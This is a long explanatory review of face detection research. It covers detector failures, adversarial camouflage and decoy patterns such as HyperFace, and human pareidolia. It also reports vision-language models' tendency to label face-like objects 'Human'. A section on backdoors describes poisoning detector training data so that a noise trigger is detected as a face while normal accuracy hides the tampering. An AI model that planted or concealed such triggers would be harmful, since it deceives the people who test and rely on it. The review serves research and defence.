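Detectors still had trouble with painted faces in 2021, even when the paint was not designed to prevent detection. Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues collected 500 pairs of online photographs showing people with and without facial tattoos or paint. They ran dlib, MTCNN and a commercial detector on the photographs and counted those in which each detector found no face.

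| Share of the face covered | dlib | MTCNN | Commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tattoo or paint | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Less than a third | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| One to two thirds | 6.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| More than two thirds | 13.6% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

The true miss rates are somewhat higher, because a box on the wrong part of the picture still counted as a detection. Many of the missed faces had paint or tattoos near the eyes, but large designs usually cover the mouth and nose as well. The researchers could identify a face in every picture when they assembled the collection, so the missed ones are human-only faces. They did not test RetinaFace. MTCNN had a perfect score on masks but missed 20 percent of the faces here, so success with one kind of covering may not carry over to another.

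Noise was still difficult for several detectors in later tests. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and three academic neural networks on more than five million altered pictures from four collections. On one collection, noise was the hardest alteration for five of the six detectors, and changing the brightness was the easiest for five. This resembles the Facebook result, though zoom blur caused the most trouble on two other collections.

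Dooley and colleagues compared each detector's boxes on altered pictures with its own boxes on the originals. A slight shift in a box could lower the score, so their results don't show what share of faces the detectors missed. Five of the six detectors were more sensitive to alterations when the original scene was dimly lit. This is consistent with Facebook's success with darkened pictures, because Wilber and colleagues darkened photographs that already contained the contrasts, which a photograph taken in poor light may never have recorded clearly. All six detectors were also more sensitive to alterations in pictures of darker-skinned people, but this difference disappeared in dim light.

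Detectors also miss faces that nobody is trying to hide, such as those of newborn babies in hospital. Feeding tubes, tape and eye covers often hide part of a baby's face, and the lighting varies. *InfantFace* (Bin-Obaid, Cobo and colleagues, 2026) tested three general detectors on 1,026 pictures of 57 babies. Average precision was 54 percent for MTCNN, 81 percent for SCRFD and 85 percent for DSFD, although all three scored at least 98 percent on single-face pictures from WIDER FACE. The coverings may not be the only reason, since babies' faces are also proportioned differently from those of the adults and older children in most training sets.

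Bin-Obaid and colleagues then fine-tuned their own detector on 1,026 pictures of 56 other babies. Its average precision rose from 87 to 96 percent, so the test pictures contained enough evidence for a detector trained on similar ones to find most of the faces. The improvement may not extend to other hospitals. Bin-Obaid and colleagues describe an earlier detector for babies, by Hausmann and colleagues, whose accuracy fell from 99 to 62.7 percent on a separate set of 14 infants.

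## Patterns that detectors accept and people do not

RetinaFace detected no face in about 99 percent of the face-like regions that Chen and colleagues tested, so it probably accepts an even smaller share of patterns that look nothing like a face. Most of what researchers know about patterns that only detectors accept as faces therefore comes from images designed to fool a detector.

McCoyd and Wagner considered how a visitor could make a camera system count an extra person by carrying a notebook whose cover pattern the system detects as a face. A guard would notice a visitor holding up a photograph of a face, but might ignore a notebook held casually against the chest. Their 2016 experiments tested only face detection, using only Viola-Jones, so they don't show whether a recognition program would match the pattern to a particular person.

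### Why blending failed and searching worked

Blending a face evenly with granite, sand or grey failed to hide it from people while keeping it detectable. With granite, Viola-Jones stopped detecting the face at 16 percent cover, long before McCoyd and Wagner stopped seeing it. They also tried replacing randomly chosen pixels, with 300 versions at each level of cover. Viola-Jones still detected the face in a few versions with 29 percent granite, but the face was visible in all of them. Some choices of pixels evidently preserved detection for longer than others. The search that finally worked took advantage of this by undoing every change that stopped Viola-Jones from detecting the face.

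The earlier example of an eye band and cheeks helps explain the difference. A window passed if the cheeks were brighter than the eye band by at least 35. Suppose each area has 64 pixels and the cover picture is plain white, with a value of 255.

| Picture | Eye band | Cheeks | Difference | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original face | 80 | 140 | 60 | Yes |
| Every pixel mixed half and half with white | 168 | 198 | 30 | No |
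| All the cheek pixels and 51 eye pixels turned white | 219 | 255 | 36 | Yes |

In the last picture, 90 percent of the pixels are white, but the 13 eye pixels that keep their original value make the eye band just dark enough. A person would see a few scattered dots. The real detector has thousands of features and corrects for contrast, which makes the search much harder, but each feature also depends on totals, and many different sets of pixels have the same total. The search could change each of the 11,520 pixels separately, while blending can change only the share of the cover picture.

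The last picture still contains a cue that people use, since its eye band is darker than its cheeks, though the contrast is weaker and broken into dots. McCoyd and Wagner's own pictures sometimes showed similar traces. They could see a grid pattern in the face area of at least one, and in later tests a faint shadow of a face tended to remain if the search changed the pixels in very small steps.

McCoyd and Wagner were the only human judges, so their results are much too weak to support their abstract's claim that "no human" would see a face in the pictures.

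### Pictures that have to survive a camera

None of these pictures worked once McCoyd and Wagner displayed them on a tablet and filmed them with a webcam. They then repeated the search with software that imitated the camera by adding blur, noise and changes in contrast. With a white cover, Viola-Jones detected a face in 97 percent of real webcam images of the best picture. Three other pictures from the same run reached 9, 18 and 70 percent. The two worst had scored 100 percent in the simulation, so the simulation was only a rough guide. The tablet stood in a low-glare box in front of a fixed webcam, and a notebook in a moving hand would be harder to detect reliably.

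McCoyd and Wagner thought the successful picture looked like abstract art made of dots, and they concede that it was easier to notice than the earlier ones. The attack failed with granite. They could still recognise a face until about 9,000 steps, but detection through the webcam had already dropped to zero after 6,000.

Blur is a likely explanation, though they did not test it. Blurring smears isolated dots into their surroundings but leaves the larger areas of light and dark, which people also use to find a face. If this explanation is right, making a picture robust enough for a camera also makes it harder to hide from people.

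### The pixels that mattered most to Viola-Jones

McCoyd and Wagner briefly describe, as a failure, an attempt that gives more direct evidence about the cues people and detectors share. They measured how far they could change each small region towards the cover picture before Viola-Jones stopped detecting the face. They then made the largest changes to the regions that mattered least, and repeated the process until little remained except the parts the detection depended on. The result was still easy to recognise as a face.

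One would expect this if Viola-Jones and people rely on many of the same parts of a face, such as the dark eyes.

Viola-Jones also accepted the granite picture, so the two attempts differ mainly in how visible the face remains to people. The sensitivity method changed whole regions and preserved recognisable features. The random search changed single pixels, and McCoyd and Wagner think its randomness hid the face better. People may need the dark marks to look like eyes, whereas Viola-Jones needs only the right brightness totals. The evidence is thin, though, because the paper shows only one example from the sensitivity method, and McCoyd and Wagner knew what they were looking at.

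### HyperFace and other decoys

A decoy can fool a detector without hiding anything from people. Harvey's *HyperFace* describes a textile pattern of false faces to be worn around the real one. His earlier project, CV Dazzle, altered the wearer's own face. HyperFace exploits the way some programs keep only the largest or most confident detection. If a decoy scores higher than the wearer's face, such a program will select the decoy. Harvey presented the idea in December 2016 and exhibited it at the Sundance Film Festival the following month, as part of a Hyphen-Labs art project about black women and technology.

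The decoys exaggerate the contrasts that OpenCV's standard Viola-Jones program looks for in a frontal face. According to Vice's *countersurveillance textiles trick computer vision software*, an early prototype produced more than 1,200 possible detections. That number probably includes many boxes that the program would normally discard. In the demonstration on his page, Harvey searched for faces as small as 24 pixels and displayed boxes that no other detection had confirmed. He also shows a photograph in which the decoys scored higher than the wearer's face, but gives no success rates.

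Harvey doesn't report whether people see faces in the HyperFace fabric. Many might, because people also use the contrasts it exaggerates as cues to a face. HyperFace is therefore good evidence that a pattern can trigger Viola-Jones when no real face is present, but weak evidence that the detector uses different cues from people.

Harvey dates the design to 2015, before neural networks were as widely used, and says that its value as camouflage "has now passed". The camouflage depended on many systems using the same OpenCV program, so that a pattern which fooled one would fool them all, and this stopped being the case with neural networks. He never sold the pattern or tested it on any other detector, and he warns that it doesn't make anyone invisible.

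Newer detectors can find both a decoy face and the wearer's real face. Ibsen and colleagues photographed people wearing T-shirts with a face printed on the front. Across all poses, dlib, MTCNN and RetinaFace found more than 99 percent of the printed faces on average. When the wearers looked straight ahead with their faces uncovered, all three also found every real face.

When the wearers looked to the left, dlib's average confidence score was 0.52 for the face printed on the shirt and 0.30 for the real one, so a program that kept only the highest-scoring detection would often choose the shirt. RetinaFace averaged 0.98 for each face. People can also see a face on the shirt, so the experiment tests decoys rather than a disagreement between people and detectors about what looks like a face.

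In *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024) placed adversarial patches, which are decoys computed by an optimisation program, outside the face and ran S3FD, a neural-network detector, on 3,000 pictures. One older type of patch led to 38,235 false detections, almost 13 per picture, but S3FD still found 2,967 of the 3,000 real faces. Some of the false detections may have been badly placed boxes around the real face, since the researchers counted any box with an overlap score below 0.5 as false.

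Only 7 percent of the boxes were correct, and average precision was lower still, at 4 percent. That can happen only if the false detections tended to have higher confidence scores than the correct ones. So Harvey's idea could still work against a program that keeps one face per picture, but not against one that examines every box. Okano and colleagues did not ask people what they saw in the patches.

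### Patches that came out looking like faces

*Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes a patch meant to prevent neural networks from detecting real faces. The patch was "universal", meaning that the same one had to work on everybody. A program pasted it onto each face in the training pictures, covering about a quarter of the marked area, and adjusted it solely to lower the scores of the real faces.

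The patches gradually came to look like faces, although nothing in this objective asked for that. It happened when the program started from random noise, a lemon or a parachute, and it happened with four designs of detector. The detectors also reported the patches themselves as faces. These results are for the easiest part of the WIDER FACE validation set:

| Patch on each face | Precision | Recall |
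|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 73.4% |
| Random noise | 99.1% | 54.9% |
| Photograph of a face (three tried) | 51.8–98.4% | 30.2–39.5% |
| Optimised only to hide real faces, starting from noise | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Optimised to hide real faces without adding false ones (best method) | 98.2% | 20.6% |

Recall is low even without a patch because Yang and colleagues counted only detections with a confidence above 0.99.

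They emphasise that a plain photograph of a face can't replace the optimised patch. But the photographs still reduced recall to between 30 and 40 percent, while noise and pictures of objects left it between 52 and 55 percent. Part of the patch's effect therefore seems to come from looking like a face.

How the detector learned to place boxes may explain this. During training, a box counted as background if its overlap score with a marked face was below 0.4. If the detector treats the patch as the face, a box around the whole head has an overlap score of only about 0.25 with it, so the correct box could seem a poor fit. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

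The optimisation program had no information about human vision. If its patches still look like faces to people, the detectors must respond to some of the same visual structure. Bardon and colleagues tailored pictures to monkey face cells, and people rarely called those pictures faces. But Bardon and colleagues asked naive observers, while Yang and colleagues judged the resemblance themselves. A fair test would show the patches to people who didn't know what they were for.

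When Yang and colleagues removed half of a face-like patch, recall recovered to between 31 and 47 percent, depending on which half was missing. Precision rose to between 82 and 99 percent, so the detector had mostly stopped reporting the patch as a face. The detector may have needed the full arrangement, but the remaining half also covered less of the real face.

Yang and colleagues then changed the objective so that the program also lowered the score of any box on the patch. The researchers no longer saw faces in the new patches, and the detector no longer classified the patches as faces, but three versions of the method still reduced recall to between 21 and 26 percent. A detector can evidently share cues with people and still be sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to them. The earlier, face-like patches hid more real faces, but they would not suit someone who wants the detector to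 report no faces.

The face-like patches also transferred between detectors. Yang and colleagues made patches using three other detector designs and tested them on their main detector. Its recall fell to 30, 29 and 4 percent, and its precision fell to between 33 and 43 percent, so it was also reporting many of these patches as faces. The detectors were all trained on WIDER FACE, which may explain why they responded to similar patterns.

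### A square of noise that counts as a face

A detector can also learn to accept a pattern that looks nothing like a face. In *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden responses planted in a network by tampering with its training data. They trained RetinaFace-type detectors on data in which some squares of random noise with a blue border were labelled "face".

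The two tampered detectors then found these squares with average precisions of 95.5 and 96.7 percent. A fainter pattern laid over part of the picture worked almost as well, at 92.3 and 95.4 percent. Average precision on ordinary faces stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the untampered detectors' scores, so a standard accuracy test wouldn't reveal the tampering. Printed squares also consistently produced false detections in front of a camera, although Le Roux and colleagues give no counts. In a separate test, a program meant to reject fake faces accepted up to 71.4 percent of the planted patterns that reached it.

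Le Roux and colleagues did not show the squares to people, but a bordered square of noise has no eyes, mouth or head outline. The granite picture still contained traces of a real face, so the square is a clearer example of a pattern that only a detector accepts as a face. Like the coloured dots that Petsiuk and colleagues added beside fire hydrants, the squares show what a detector can learn from altered training data, but ordinary training may not produce cues this arbitrary.

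Le Roux and colleagues recommend checking each detection with a second detector that someone else trained, because it is unlikely to have learned the same planted response. They did not measure how well this works. The check would probably help less against patches like those of Yang and colleagues, which can fool detectors other than the one used to make them.

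## Faces that people see in objects

Only a tampered detector reports a face in a bordered square of noise, but most people can see one in a car's headlights and grille. Seeing faces in objects like this is called pareidolia, from the Greek *para* ("beside" or "instead") and *eidōlon* ("image"). *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia* uses the word for any meaningful image that people perceive in an ambiguous stimulus, such as an animal in a rock formation.

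Pareidolia differs from hallucination because it starts from something outside the viewer, such as marks on tree bark that look like a face. *Pareidolia in a Built Environment as a Complex Phenomenological Ambiguous Stimuli* adds that people who experience it know that what they see isn't real. Early writers treated pareidolia as a symptom of psychosis, but Hamilton and colleagues cite later studies that found it in healthy adults and infants.

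Seeing a face in an object also differs from mistaking the object for a person. A man who mistakes a coat on a hook for an intruder believes somebody is there, though he may not see a face. People who see a smiling face in wood grain, an example from Chen and colleagues, do not believe the wood is a person.

### How quickly the brain responds

People might see faces in objects because certain shapes automatically trigger the brain's usual response to a face. Or they might first recognise an object and then reinterpret its parts as eyes and a mouth. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) tested these explanations in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain* by measuring when the brain starts to respond differently to face-like objects and ordinary ones.

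The study used 32 photographs of face-like objects, 32 of human faces, and 32 of ordinary objects, each matched to one of the face-like objects. Twenty online workers rated how easily they could see a face in each picture, from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 9.96 for human faces, 6.27 for face-like objects, and 0.70 for the matched objects.

Twenty-two other people then saw each picture for 0.2 seconds while sensors around the head recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity. They judged whether the picture tilted left or right and were not asked to look for faces. Wardle and colleagues trained a program to tell from the recordings which kind of picture a person was seeing, then tested it on pictures not used in training.

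The program best separated face-like objects from matched objects about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It separated human faces from objects equally early, but its accuracy for human faces peaked again at about 260 milliseconds, which did not happen for face-like objects. By then, the brain's response to face-like objects was more like its response to ordinary objects than to human faces. Wardle and colleagues conclude that a fast, broadly tuned process first responds to the face-like object as a face, and later processing corrects the error.

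The early peak is hard to explain if people have to reinterpret the object slowly before they see a face. However, Wardle and colleagues point out that people keep seeing the face long after the first quarter of a second, so the later change in brain activity doesn't mean that they stop seeing it.

They also scanned 16 people to find out where the brain makes this distinction. Activity in two face-selective areas, including the fusiform face area, distinguished face-like objects from matched ones, but activity in the areas they examined for objects and scenes did not.

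### Recordings from inside the brain

Sensors outside the head show only roughly where brain activity comes from. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) used electrodes that surgeons had already implanted in 44 people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. The electrodes had 2,695 recording contacts in and around the underside of the brain, where the main face-selective areas lie.

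The patients watched six pictures a second. Every sixth picture was a human face in some sequences and a face-like object in others, and the rest were ordinary objects. Activity that repeated six times a second was a response to pictures in general, while activity that repeated once a second had to come from whatever distinguished the sixth picture.

| What the contact distinguished from ordinary objects | Contacts |
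|---|---|
| Human faces only | 591 |
| Both human faces and face-like objects | 162 |
| Face-like objects only | 20 |

Of the 182 contacts that responded selectively to face-like objects, 162 (89 percent) also responded selectively to human faces. The other 20 were scattered and responded weakly. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues therefore found no separate area for illusory faces. A contact averages the activity of millions of neurons, so two neighbouring groups of cells could in principle produce this overlap. But contacts that responded strongly to human faces also tended to respond strongly to face-like objects, which makes separate groups less likely.

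In the part of the fusiform gyrus where responses were largest, the selective response also began at similar times, after 126 milliseconds for human faces and 136 for face-like objects. This difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The response to face-like objects lasted until about 600 milliseconds, so some activity that separates them from ordinary objects continues well after the change that Wardle and colleagues observed.

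At the shared contacts, the response to face-like objects was only 27 percent as strong as the response to human faces. The objects lack some of the cues of human faces, such as skin colour, which could make each response weaker. Patients may also have seen a face in some of the objects and not in others, in which case the average would combine strong responses with none. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because the patients were watching for colour changes in a small cross and never reported whether they saw a face.

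### Expectation and hints

Expectation may still play a role even though the first response is fast. Romagnano, Kubon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia*, found signals travelling forwards from earlier visual areas and back towards them while people looked at such images. *I've just seen a face*, a paper on chimpanzees, also describes two mechanisms in people. One responds automatically to a "top-heavy" pattern, two shapes side by side above a third. The other is a deliberate search for facial features, often after an instruction, which can succeed even when that pattern isn't clearly present.

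A hint can change what people report seeing in a cloud. For *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) built a program that predicts which animals people will see in a cloud. The program looks for animals it can turn the cloud into with small changes. People initially reported the predicted animal in 49 of 456 judgements (11 percent). After they watched a short video of the cloud changing into the animal and back, they reported it in the original cloud in 138 (30 percent). They could also tell from the video which answer the researchers had in mind, so some may have reported an animal they could barely see.

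Even after the video, participants saw no animal in 42 percent of their responses. Two image-recognition models, CLIP and OneFormer, found no animals in any of the 250 original cloud segments. A model that finds nothing in a cloud therefore gives the same answer as many of the people who look at it, and comparing the model with only one person can exaggerate the difference between people and software.

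### One person's judgement of 5,000 pictures

The same problem affects Faces in Things, the collection on which Hamilton and colleagues tested RetinaFace. MIT CSAIL's article about the project, *AI pareidolia*, notes that earlier studies typically used only 20 to 30 pictures. Faces in Things is far larger, but a single annotator labelled all of it. The researchers checked the labels for errors and unreasonable answers but acknowledge that the labels still reflect one person's view.

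The annotator also answered questions about each face. She rated 69 percent as easy to spot, 17 percent as medium and 14 percent as hard. She thought 25 percent looked most like a human, 21 percent like an animal and 21 percent like a cartoon. The rest looked like robots, aliens or other things. About half had a neutral expression and 31 percent looked happy.

*The strength of face pareidolia varies across images* (Villani and Maiello, 2026) tested whether other people share an annotator's sense of how hard it is to see faces in particular pictures. Seven observers viewed 25 pictures from each difficulty level and 25 control images. In the harder pictures, they found fewer faces, took longer to respond and rated the faces as less face-like. The correlation between observers' ratings of individual pictures averaged 0.70, out of a maximum of 1. This small group therefore shared the annotator's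 sense of difficulty, although some observers consistently saw stronger faces than others did.

Villani and Maiello fine-tuned two versions of RetinaFace on the collection, and both also gave lower confidence scores to the harder pictures. If the networks learned only from the boxes, as detectors usually do, their training data did not indicate which faces were hard. The properties that make an illusory face hard for people to see probably also make it hard for a detector trained to find such faces.

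### Do animal faces close half the gap?

RetinaFace became better at detecting face-like objects after Hamilton and colleagues fine-tuned it on animal faces from AnimalWeb, a collection of 22,451 faces from 334 species. The table gives the average precision of both versions on face-like objects, and the last four rows show the results of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
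| Nothing further | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces (control) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Face-like objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal faces and face-like objects | 36.4% | 31.7% |

They report that animal faces close "around half of the gap" between a network trained on human faces and one trained on face-like objects. The share can be calculated from the table:

share of the gap closed = (animal − control) ÷ (face-like objects − control)

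MobileNet: (16.7 − 9.8) ÷ (33.9 − 9.8) = 6.9 ÷ 24.1 ≈ 29 percent

ResNet50: (15.4 − 3.6) ÷ (27.1 − 3.6) = 11.8 ÷ 23.5 ≈ 50 percent

The claim is right for ResNet50 but not for MobileNet, although the paper makes it when discussing a graph of MobileNet results. The conference slides by Hamilton and colleagues give slightly different figures. The score was 9 percent before training on face-like objects and 36 percent after, and animal faces gave a relative improvement of 92 percent, which would close about 31 percent of the gap between those scores. The Sobel filter gave a relative improvement of 21 percent, so animal faces had a much larger effect.

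This gap also differs from the gap between detectors and people. The training set contained only about 3,500 pictures of face-like objects, and a network trained on them still scored far below 100 percent, the score for perfect agreement with the annotator. Another person wouldn't agree with her perfectly either, and nobody has measured the average precision a second person would reach. The table therefore can't show how much of the human ability to see faces in objects is explained by animal faces.

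Other results support a connection between animal faces and face-like objects. Of the training changes that Hamilton and colleagues tried, fine-tuning on face-like objects improved the detection of animal faces the most. When they had a network classify faces as well as find them, it confused animal faces and face-like objects with each other more often than it confused either with human faces. In a network trained on both animals and objects, the internal values for these two kinds of face were also close together and separate from those for human faces. This last result is weaker evidence, because training the network to detect both kinds may itself have brought them together.

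### Why too little or too much detail prevents a face

People see faces in clouds and electrical outlets, but not in every textured surface. Hamilton and colleagues explain why with two mathematical models, both of which predict that faces are most common in random images with a medium amount of detail.

The feature model divides a face into four regions, for the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. Each region must contain exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the three wrong kinds. Features fall at random, and λ (lambda) is the average number of each kind in a region. A standard formula for random events, the Poisson distribution, then gives

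chance of exactly one feature of a given kind = λe^(−λ)

chance of no feature of a given kind = e^(−λ)

A region needs one right feature and must avoid three wrong kinds, so its chance of being correct is

λe^(−λ) × e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) = λe^(−4λ)

The model assumes that the regions are independent, so the chance of a complete face is this number multiplied by itself four times:

P = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

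To find the peak, take the logarithm, 4 ln λ − 16λ, and set its slope to zero. This gives 4/λ = 16, so λ = 1/4. At that value, P = (1/4)⁴ × e^(−4) ≈ 0.00007, or about 1 in 14,000. The peak is a balance between two requirements:

| Average number of each feature per region (λ) | Chance that every region has its one right feature | Chance that no region has a wrong one | Chance of a face |
|---|---|---|---|
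| 0.05 | 0.0005% | 55% | 1 in 356,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.14% | 5% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.0006% | 1 in 8.9 million |

A blank wall has too few marks to form two eyes, a nose and a mouth. Gravel has plenty of marks that could serve as eyes, but it almost always has others where the cheeks and mouth should be. Similarly, people shown noise images by Paras and Webster chose pairs of dark spots with a mostly empty gap between them.

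The paper's printed general formula does not match this example. For a face with M regions, it multiplies λe^(−λ(M−1)) over all of them, which for four regions gives λ⁴e^(−12λ). This leaves out the factor e^(−λ) that comes from having only one right feature in each region, and would put the peak at λ = 1/3, with a probability of about 0.0002. The example is consistent with the model's stated assumptions, and the general formula seems to contain an error. Both versions have a peak, but its exact position means little because it also depends on choices such as whether a left eye counts as a wrong feature on the right.

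The other model compares a whole image with a template of a face. It treats every image as a sum of patterns, from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail, and each pattern has to be present in about the right strength. If a is the strength that the face requires, σ is how much the pattern typically varies in the random images, and γ is how much error the observer tolerates, the likelihood of a match is

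e^(−a² ÷ 2(σ² + γ²)) ÷ √(2π(σ² + γ²))

The likelihood for a pattern is largest when σ² + γ² = a². If the pattern's strength varies much less than that, it rarely reaches a. If it varies much more, it is spread over so wide a range that it is rarely close to a. The model multiplies the likelihoods for all the patterns, so each extra pattern in the image must also match. An image with only a few broad patterns is too blurred to resemble a face closely, while one with many patterns is very unlikely to match on all of them. The model therefore predicts that illusory faces resemble real ones in their coarse layout and differ in fine detail.

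### Counting faces in noise

To test this prediction, Hamilton and colleagues showed 14 people images of random noise at nine levels of detail, from a few large blotches to fine grain. Each person saw 90 images three times, in random order and without a time limit. The researchers asked them to count anything that felt like a face, animal or human, and there were no correct answers.

People saw the most faces at a medium level of detail, and the number peaked at or near the same level for every participant. The two halves of the group saw different sets of images and gave similar results, so a few patterns that happened to look like faces can't explain the peak. One participant, who had difficulty recognising faces, reported fewer faces than most but showed the same peak.

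Human eyes are less sensitive to very fine detail, which could also make people see fewer faces in fine noise. Hamilton and colleagues tested this by showing two more people the images at half size, which made the detail finer. The results followed a similar pattern, but two people are too few to rule out this explanation.

The researchers then ran their fine-tuned versions of RetinaFace on 5,000 noise images. These networks also detected the most faces at medium levels of detail, and so did Viola-Jones, which wasn't trained on animals or objects. This is good evidence that the peak doesn't depend on anything specific to human vision.

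But the peak is weak evidence that people and detectors use the same cues. The two mathematical models work in different ways and both produce a peak, so almost any observer that requires several features in a particular arrangement might produce one too. Hamilton and colleagues compared how many faces people and networks reported, not where in the noise they were. A person and a detector could each report three faces in an image but choose entirely different patches. Since the people in the experiment gave only a number, comparing locations would require a new experiment in which people mark each face, as Paras and Webster's observers did.

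### What training a network can show about evolution

Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people may see faces in objects partly because their ancestors needed to detect animals. A hunter has to notice where its prey is looking, and prey has to notice when a predator is watching it. A visual system general enough to detect the faces of both predators and prey might also detect faces in bark and stone.

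The fine-tuning experiment supports one step of this argument by showing that learning to detect animal faces can make a detector more prone to pareidolia.

But the experiment can't show that human pareidolia arose this way. The network learned from thousands of labelled animals, which resembles a child learning from picture books at least as much as it resembles natural selection. Horovicz and colleagues also cite work by Gupta and Dobs in which networks developed human-like pareidolia after learning to identify faces and categorise objects, so training on animal face detection isn't the only way to produce it.

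Hamilton and colleagues also point to how quickly people respond, since reacting to a predator requires speed. But people can learn to respond quickly too. Wardle and colleagues' results are evidence against a slow reinterpretation of the object, and they fit an inherited mechanism and years of practice at seeing faces equally well.

*Face pareidolia in the brain* lists studies in which human fetuses in the last three months of pregnancy, infants, rhesus monkeys, domestic chicks and tortoise hatchlings preferred face-like patterns to similar scrambled or upside-down ones. Fetuses have never seen a face, and tortoises receive no parental care, so neither could have learned the preference from looking at a parent. This suggests an inherited bias towards a simple, face-like layout, which perhaps helps animals notice other living things.

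A preference for three marks arranged like a face falls well short of seeing a face in an object. Wardle and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that macaques experience pareidolia. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues describe the evidence from other species as mixed and think the more recent studies suggest that pareidolia is specific to humans. An inherited bias could also be only the starting point, and experience of people, pets and drawings could determine which objects look like faces to an adult.

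Many of the faces in the collection were designed rather than accidental, but Hamilton and colleagues did not try training on drawn or sculpted faces. Fine-tuning RetinaFace on cartoons, masks and toys would show whether animal faces are especially useful for training. If these raised its score as much as animal faces did, the variety of the training faces would explain the improvement better than anything specific to animals.

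## Seeing a face and judging that a person is there

People who see a face in an electrical outlet judge separately that its parts are arranged like a face and that it isn't a human being.

A detector such as RetinaFace can't report seeing a face separately from judging that a person is there, because it returns either a face or nothing. Chen and colleagues found that it detected faces in 2.5 percent of the face-like regions that looked human to the annotator and 0.7 percent of the others, or about 1 percent overall. It therefore almost never mistakes an object for a person, but its output doesn't show whether it found the face-like arrangement.

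A vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, could in principle describe both an object and its resemblance to a face, for example as "an outlet that looks like a face". Chen and colleagues tested whether such models label face-like objects "Human", and whether they do so because of the face-like arrangement.

### How the models choose an answer

CLIP, the model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned to predict which images and pieces of text belong together. To classify a picture, it converts the picture into a list of numbers, converts each candidate description into another list, and returns the description whose list is most similar. These similarity scores are invented:

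| Description | Photograph of a person | Plain grey square |
|---|---|---|
| A human face | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| An animal face | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| A cartoon face | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| None of the above | 0.16 | 0.16 |

CLIP would return "a human face" for both pictures, because it has no threshold and returns whichever description scores highest. A detector with a threshold of 0.25 would reject the grey square.

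A generative model writes its answer in words. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes how LLaVA, a family of such models, does this. CLIP's image network processes the picture, another component converts the result into a form that a language model can use, and the language model calculates a probability for each possible next word. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the program always chose the most probable word, and there is always one, even when the picture is blank. For example, if "human" has a probability of 0.3 and every other word has less, the answer is "human".

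### The selectivity test

Chen and colleagues used 4,536 pictures from the collection of face-like objects and cropped each one to the marked face. They tested six models:

- two sizes of CLIP, called ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14
- three generative models, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM
- ViT, a network for images only, which assigned each region to the category whose labelled examples it most resembled on average.

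Each model had to choose among human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. In the main version of the test, each category had a short description, such as "a human face" for human and "none of the above" for other.

For 400 of the pictures, all of which looked non-human to the annotator, Chen and colleagues made three controls. One was a square of background from the same photograph. Another was the face-like region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and the last was a plain patch of the region's average colour. If a model answers "Human" because of the face-like arrangement, it should do so less often for the controls. They measured this as

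selectivity = percentage of regions called Human − percentage of controls called Human

ViT received no descriptions. The other models' results are for the main descriptions:

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
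| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 44% | 50% | 87% | 87% |
| ViT | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL called similar shares of the face-like regions Human, but their selectivity was very different:

| Control | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 59 − 12 = 47 | 51 − 52 = −1 |
| Shuffled tiles | 59 − 25 = 34 | 51 − 59 = −8 |
| Average colour | 59 − 0 = 59 | 51 − 100 = −49 |

The −1 for Qwen2-VL is mostly rounding, since the two rates differ by one picture out of 400. LLaVA-1.5 gave many of its Human answers because of the face-like arrangement. Qwen2-VL was just as likely to answer Human for a piece of background, and did so for every plain patch.

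Being forced to choose a category doesn't fully explain Qwen2-VL's answers. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 of the plain patches in a few words, it described a person in all 20. LLaVA-1.5 described walls, and SmolVLM described solid colours. Qwen2-VL also described a person standing in a room when it received no image.

Still, Qwen2-VL's answers depend partly on the picture. Across the whole collection, it labeled 75 percent of the human-looking regions Human, compared with 46 percent of the animal-looking ones. "Human" seems to be its default answer unless the picture contains enough evidence for something else. A model can therefore have a selectivity near zero and still be somewhat sensitive to what the face looks like.

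### SmolVLM's caution

SmolVLM gave few Human answers for objects, and nearly all of them were for intact face-like regions. It answered Human for 93 percent of 400 photographs of real faces, so it doesn't avoid that answer in general. Chen and colleagues conclude that it distinguishes illusory faces from real ones, much as the annotators do.

This is true of the judgement about people, but less so of the judgement about faces. SmolVLM assigned only 14 percent of the labelled regions to any of the four kinds of face, compared with 81 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and 88 percent for Qwen2-VL. SmolVLM answered "other" for most of the rest, even though a person had marked a face in every region. It may agree with people that nobody is there because it usually doesn't detect the face-like arrangement.

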